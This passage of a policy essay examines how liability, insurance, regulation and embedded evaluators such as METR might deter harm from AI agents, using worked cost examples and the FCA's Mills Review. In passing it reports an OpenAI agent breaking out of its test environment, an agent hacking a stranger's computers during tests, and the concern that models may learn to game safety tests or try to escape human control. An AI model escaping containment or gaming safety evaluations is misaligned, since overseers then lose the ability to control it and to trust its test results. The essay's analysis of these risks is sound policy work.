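Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, a developer could avoid fines under the Act when its agent hacks a stranger's computers before release. The companies were running the agents themselves, so the cases won't settle how to divide blame between a developer and a separate deployer.

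More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, Axios reports. OpenAI also faces a dozen lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. Patients have sued health insurers that deploy AI, alleging that the systems wrongly denied care their doctors had recommended.

One of the few verdicts so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a Florida jury in August 2025 found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driving system. Haykel says this was the first American jury to find a carmaker liable over such a crash. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, but Tesla's share came to about $243 million because it included $200 million in punitive damages. The driver was supposed to be supervising the car. If an agent acts unsupervised,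 a jury might put more of the blame on the firms.

### Strict liability or negligence

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, told AI companies to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But this approach depends on courts holding someone liable. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful, which leaves victims to prove negligence.

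The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would change that by making developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

A developer that has installed every reasonable safeguard may still face a 1% chance each year that its agent will do €500 million of harm. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing, and other people bear an expected loss of €5 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer bears that loss, so it has a reason to ask whether releasing the agent is worth it. The people exposed to the risk also didn't choose it, which is a good argument for making the developer pay.

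The main economic argument against strict liability is that developers would pay for all of the harm while others received part of the benefit, so they might withdraw useful systems, much as banks left FHA lending. Herbosch treats such spillover benefits as one of the few ways AI poses a distinct problem for liability law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a standard closer to negligence. Under their bill, a developer could be liable if it hadn't reasonably restricted its model's ability to hack. The bill would also cover firms that operate agents, with criminal as well as civil liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). A separate Senate draft would impose a duty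 of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of this fully settles how to divide liability among developers, hosts and deployers. Lior thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers paying a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This division is harder to apply to an open model, which a deployer can modify and run without the developer knowing.

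### Safe harbors and no-fault funds

Haykel describes two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. A *safe harbor* protects a firm from liability if it accepts outside audits and discloses how its systems work. Supporters expect firms to be more open if what they reveal can't be used against them in court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Those professionals, as the deployers, would remain responsible.

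Arlen and Kraakman object to excusing firms that have compliance programs, and propose reducing, but not removing, a firm's liability in return for disclosure. Both the objection and the remedy apply here too.

A *no-fault fund* would pay victims without anyone having to prove fault. A levy of €2 a year on each of 50 million users would cover 10,000 claims a year averaging €10,000. Victims could be paid much sooner than the British car buyers still waiting for redress. But a flat levy costs a careless firm no more per user than a careful one. To reward care, the fund would have to charge firms with worse records more, which would mean working out whose agent caused each loss.

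### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance would ensure money is available when a firm can't pay for the harm it does (the judgment-proof problem). Weil argues for combining it with strict liability. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, since no court could collect enough after an actual catastrophe.

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. An insurer can use them to remove injuries and property damage linked to generative AI from a company's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion that removes claims linked to almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals. A deployer may therefore have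 to buy separate AI cover or pay claims itself.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious because many deployers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million this year. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about €10 million and will rarely pay more than €20 million. If one faulty update would hit all of them at once, the expected payout is still €10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing €1 billion. It would have to hold far more capital or charge much higher premiums, and a government that made the insurance compulsory might have to cover the largest losses itself.

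## Whether the conditions for deterrence hold for AI deployers

If insurers won't cover an agent's mistakes, the deployer has to pay for them itself. Whether that makes the deployer more careful depends on the same conditions that mattered for banks. Deployers meet some of these conditions better than banks do and others less well.

| Condition | Large banks after 2008 | Deployers of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
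| Detection | Regulators probably saw a minority of breaches | Logs make breaches easier to find, but few victims may complain |
| Size | Banks could pay almost any fine | Large firms can pay, but new ones often can't |
| Speed | Penalties often came years later | Errors can show up within days, but courts are no faster |
| Reach | Shareholders paid and executives seldom did | The same, and a penalty can't deter the agent itself |
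| A knowable standard | Fairly clear for mis-selling, unclear for FHA loans | Fairly clear for everyday errors, unclear for precautions |

### Detection

A trader can rig a benchmark in a conversation that nobody records, whereas an AI agent acts through software, which can log everything it does. An investigator can check a random sample instead of reading the whole log. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action, whether the agent took a million actions or a billion.

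Logs help an investigator only if the harm is recognizable in them. The log of an agent that switches home insurance would show that the old policy ended a week before the new one began, but the log of an agent that refuses loans might not show whether a refusal was fair. Unless the law sets requirements, the deployer also decides what to log and how long to keep it. A firm that keeps good records may be collecting evidence against itself, a problem Arlen and Kraakman raised about internal audits.

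People harmed by a stranger's agent may not know whom to blame. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on how AI could change consumer finance, notes that the UK has no registry of firms that operate agents and doesn't require agents to identify themselves. A business that deals with an agent can't tell it from an impostor.

Other victims know whom to blame but never complain. Better Markets, an American campaign group, describes a lawsuit by families who say UnitedHealth used an AI model to deny care to elderly patients, knowing it had a 90% error rate. The complaint says the insurer relied on patients lacking the knowledge, resources or acuity to appeal. These are allegations, though the court let the case proceed and ordered the company to disclose the algorithm. Any deployer whose victims rarely complain has the same incentive not to fix errors.

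Some consumers also expect protection they don't have. In a survey for the Mills Review, about 26% of British adults said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few knew that the formal routes to compensation wouldn't apply.

A regulator could find small, scattered losses without waiting for complaints. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to spot patterns across firms. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that firms would report continuously instead of periodically, and that human supervisors would still make the key decisions. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run software agents that collect anonymized data from many firms. Both are only plans, but if they worked, a regulator could notice that 1,000 customers of one firm had each lost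 £200, a pattern no single customer could see.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm's agent takes a million actions a year, and 1,000 of them cost a customer £200 each. The total harm is £200,000. Only 2% of the victims claim, so the firm pays 20 people a total of £4,000.

The firm could spend £50,000 a year on a monitoring system that prevents 80% of the harmful actions. The system is worth having because it would prevent £160,000 of harm. But it would save the firm only £3,200 in compensation, so the firm doesn't buy it.

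The saving would have to grow about sixteenfold to change the firm's decision. The table shows what would and wouldn't be enough.

| Change | Liability without monitoring | Saving from monitoring | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4,000 | £3,200 | No |
| Courts double the compensation | £8,000 | £6,400 | No |
| A third of victims claim | £66,700 | £53,300 | Yes |
| A compensation scheme reaches 75% of victims | £150,000 | £120,000 | Yes |
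| Courts multiply compensation by 50 | £200,000 | £160,000 | Yes |
| The agent takes 20 million actions, and monitoring costs the same | £80,000 | £64,000 | Yes |

The compensation scheme assumes the participation rate that the FCA expects for car loans. The scheme would work here because a regulator does the searching and victims need to do little.

Multiplying compensation by 50 follows Arlen and Kraakman's rule of dividing the harm by the probability of detection. Each claimant would receive £10,000 for a £200 loss, which would encourage more people to claim. If 20% of victims came forward, the firm would owe £2m, ten times the harm it did.

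The last row depends on whether monitoring software costs about the same no matter how many actions it checks. If it does, large deployers have more reason to buy it than small ones.

A negligence rule wouldn't help, even if courts held that every careful firm must monitor its agent. The firm would still face only 20 claims, so ignoring the rule would cost £4,000 and obeying it would cost £50,000. A regulator could instead order the firm to buy the system, but if the system cost £200,000, the order would waste £40,000.

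These figures leave out the firm's reputation. A well-known company might pay for monitoring because it fears losing customers, but customers won't leave over losses that nobody notices.

### Size and speed

A large bank that deploys an agent can pay for mistakes as easily as before, but a new company often can't, and an agent lets such a company do far more harm than its size would suggest. Selling insurance to millions of people used to require a network of branches, and any firm that owned one had assets a court could take. Now a company with ten employees can run an agent that deals with millions of customers.

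Raising liability may have no effect on such a company. In the worked example, suppose the compensation scheme reaches 75% of victims but the firm has only £60,000. Without monitoring, it owes £150,000 and goes bankrupt. With monitoring, it spends £50,000 and still owes £30,000, so it goes bankrupt anyway and has no financial reason to buy the monitoring system.

Delay also weakens a penalty more for a new company than for a bank. For a bank that discounts future money at 8% a year, a £1m penalty due in six years is equivalent to paying about £630,000 today. For a startup whose investors expect 30% a year, the equivalent is about £207,000, and the startup may not exist in six years.

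Penalties could come sooner for deployers of AI agents than they did for banks. The bank penalties came late partly because misconduct took years to surface, whereas an agent's log can show a faulty insurance switch the same day. A deployer required to check its logs and refund customers within a month would be paying while the people responsible were still at the firm. But if the firm disputes that it owes anything, the case could take as long as the one over car loans.

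### Whom the penalty reaches

A fine does not deter an AI agent, so it can work only by influencing the people who choose the model, decide what it may do and monitor the results.

Changing an agent's behavior is in one way easier than changing a bank's. To stop PPI mis-selling, banks had to change the habits of thousands of salespeople whose pay depended on sales. A deployer can change the instructions for every copy of its agent at once, and the agent earns no commission. But an agent might not follow its instructions, as happened when OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment, and the deployer can't discipline an agent as it would an employee.

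Often only the developer can correct the underlying fault, but a financial firm in Britain remains responsible for outcomes whoever built the model, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues). The deployer therefore has to put pressure on the developer, for example by demanding that it share the cost of errors or by switching to another model. Small deployers may lack the bargaining power to do this. In a British survey cited by Better Markets, three suppliers provided over 40% of the AI models that financial firms used.

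The executive who approves the agent may also gain more from it than they would lose from a fine on the firm, like the bank executive with the £1m bonus. The Senior Managers Regime is meant to close that gap, and the FCA has asked how well it would work with autonomous AI.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to lead the review, which the FCA published in July 2026. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) says the work included a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Firms and others also sent 140 written submissions.

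Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human does, and judges how well the Senior Managers Regime would work at each.

| Level | Human role | Example | The Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Operator*, who uses AI as a tool | AI summarizes a product's terms | Works well |
| 2 | *Collaborator*, who works with AI | AI and a customer compare savings accounts | Works well |
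| 3 | *Consultant*, who decides after AI recommends | AI drafts a plan for switching accounts | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI |
| 4 | *Approver*, who authorizes what AI prepares | AI prepares a transfer for approval | Responsibility is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5 | *Observer*, who monitors while AI acts within set limits | AI makes transfers and logs them | Responsibility is clear but harder to exercise, and human control is hard to demonstrate |

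Only level 5 AI systems act without a person approving each step, so these truly autonomous systems put the most strain on the regime.

The hard part is showing "reasonable steps." At level 4, a manager can point to the employee who approved each action. But if that employee approves 2,000 actions in a seven-hour day, each one gets less than 13 seconds. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the employee has to spot two among the 2,000. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or trust the AI too readily. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a firm is unlikely to satisfy the regime just by saying that a person was "in the loop." They advise firms to write down what that person should do and when they can intervene.

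At level 5, the manager has to rely on testing the agent beforehand, limiting what it can do and monitoring it afterwards. Suppose the head of personal lending tests an agent thoroughly in January and checks a sample of its loans every three months. In March the developer updates the model she tested, and the share of improper loans rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Her next check finds the problem in April, after hundreds of customers have received improper loans. Regulators haven't settled whether quarterly checks would be enough.

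The fine on Abarca, who trusted TSB's supplier, suggests that a manager who accepts a developer's test results without checking them risks a penalty. But checking whether a supplier's computers are ready is much easier than predicting what a large AI model will do.

Mills suggests that better testing tools and less opaque models may eventually make it easier to show that reasonable steps were taken. Until then, the FCA could explain what it expects. It was due to publish examples of good and poor practice by the end of 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The FCA's board still has to decide which of the review's recommendations to adopt.

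Mills also argues in the regime's favor that if firms race to adopt AI, they may come to treat fines as "a priced risk rather than a constraint", and that personal accountability could stop them. The worry is reasonable, because the largest companies have paid little in fines relative to their size. But accountability will restrain managers only if they expect regulators to enforce it, and regulators have won very few cases.

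No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, which shows that firms can tolerate the regime. But the review didn't test whether the regime had changed any manager's behavior, so it doesn't show deterrence.

### A knowable standard

For everyday errors, deployers mostly know what the law expects. For example, a firm shouldn't leave a customer uninsured or refuse a refund that its chatbot promised. But deployers don't know how much testing and monitoring will count as careful.

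Existing bank rules are only a limited help with AI agents. Kurshan and colleagues point out that American guidance on *model risk*, the danger of relying on a faulty model, was developed for mathematical models that stay the same once a bank has checked them. Agents can behave differently from one day to the next, so checking them once isn't enough. Better Markets reports that regulators revised the guidance in April 2026, for the first time in 15 years, but left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

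Firms may respond to this uncertainty by using agents less. Mills expects that if a financial firm can't tell who would pay for mistakes made by another company's agent, it will make the customer confirm every step. That would prevent some errors, but the customer would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Banks made a similar choice when they left FHA lending.

The standard is least clear for the most serious risks, which mainly concern developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on safety tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor therefore has no clear standard to check a developer against, and neither would a court deciding whether the developer had been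 negligent.

### Evaluators inside AI developers

Bank supervisors don't need a complete standard in advance, because they can examine a bank from the inside and tell it what to fix. The nearest equivalent in AI is an arrangement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to do this with METR. It said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions.

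Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR published two reports on November 5 that show how this balance works. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and it was able to disagree with the company publicly.

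The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust its judgment.

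Gyges doubts that they should. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before Anthropic announced that the access had begun, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

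METR's public disagreement with Anthropic weakens the objection about independence, but not the one about authority. An examiner who finds bad controls at a bank works for an agency that can limit the bank's growth for years, while METR can only publish what it finds. Publication can hurt, as it did when depositors left banks after regulators' orders against them became public, but nobody has shown that AI customers react the same way.

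METR's findings are also less likely to deter other developers. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks reacted to an order against another bank when the same regulator could act against them next, but a developer can't infer from a critical METR report on another company that it will face an order itself.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Apollo evaluates AI models, so it has an interest in more access, but the conditions it lists are sensible. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

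These arrangements cover developers. A bank that deploys an agent still has its usual supervisors, but a retailer that deploys one may have nobody checking how it uses the agent until something goes wrong.

### The case for relying on liability

Liability has a large advantage when a technology is new, because nobody has to know the right precautions in advance. More than 20 frontier AI models came out in the months Mills spent on the review. A rule written for one model might require a safeguard that the next doesn't need. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes can change its safeguards as soon as it finds better ones.

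Suppose that, in the worked example, a compensation scheme reaches 75% of victims and the firm finds that a more reliable model would prevent 70% of the harmful actions for an extra £20,000 a year.

| | Monitoring system | More reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Harm prevented | £160,000 | £140,000 |
| Benefit to everyone, after the cost | £110,000 | £120,000 |
| Saving to the firm, after the cost | £70,000 | £85,000 |

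If the firm can choose only one, it will choose the better model, which is also the better option for society as a whole. A regulator that had ordered every firm to buy the monitoring system would have prevented that choice.

Liability can also apply to firms that specific rules don't cover. The FCA regulates particular activities, such as giving financial advice. Mills worries that a general-purpose AI tool could influence a customer in much the same way without carrying out any of those activities. Ordinary consumer law may still give the customer a claim in some cases.

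When several firms contribute to a harm, courts can hold them jointly liable. Better Markets argues that this gives the data supplier, the developer and the deployer each a reason to watch for problems. It expects courts to make deployers pay for almost any harm their agents do, especially after a major failure. The Air Canada case is consistent with that prediction, but one small claim against an airline is little evidence of what courts will do in much larger ones. Better Markets also campaigns for firms to be held responsible, so it favors the outcome it predicts.

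The retreat from FHA lending is a warning about relying on liability alone. If an established insurer withdraws its AI agent because it fears lawsuits, and its customers switch to an app from a company with almost no assets, the insurer's liability falls, but those customers may be in more danger than before.

### Harm that liability can't prevent

Liability works best when money can repair the harm, as when a firm refunds a customer £200. Money can't bring back a patient who died or make stolen medical records private again, but the threat of paying could still prevent such harm if the payment were large enough and the firm could afford it.

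No firm can pay for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has £1bn in assets, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its agent will do £100bn of harm. A £1m safeguard that halved this risk would prevent £5m of expected harm a year, so it is clearly worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than £1bn, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only £50,000. Insurance could close this gap only if insurers were willing to cover £100bn, and they are already excluding much smaller AI risks.

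Deterrence also depends partly on example. Other banks could see from Wells Fargo how much a growth cap costs, but AI developers need to be careful before the first irreversible catastrophe, so deterrence cannot rely on them learning from the penalty that follows it.

Some harm has no wrongdoer to sue. In the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers withdrew about $42bn in a day, a quarter of its deposits. Better Markets imagines AI agents that manage companies' cash causing a similar run in seconds, because many of them use similar models and would react to the same warning at once. Each agent would be protecting its own client and breaking no law, but together they could destroy a bank. The firms that deployed them would owe nothing, so liability would give them no reason to prevent the run. Authorities would need to have a way to slow withdrawals in place before the run started. The circuit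 breakers that now pause stock trading during a panic may be too slow for agents that act in milliseconds.

Other rules made in advance would make liability more effective. Requiring deployers to keep logs and identify their agents would let more victims prove their claims, and requiring minimum assets or insurance would help deployers pay them. The government could then reserve stricter controls for irreversible actions. Mills expects financial firms to make a similar distinction themselves, automating routine tasks that are easy to reverse and keeping stronger controls on those with serious consequences. For example, an agent might move a customer's savings between two accounts without asking, but need a person's approval to cash in a pension.
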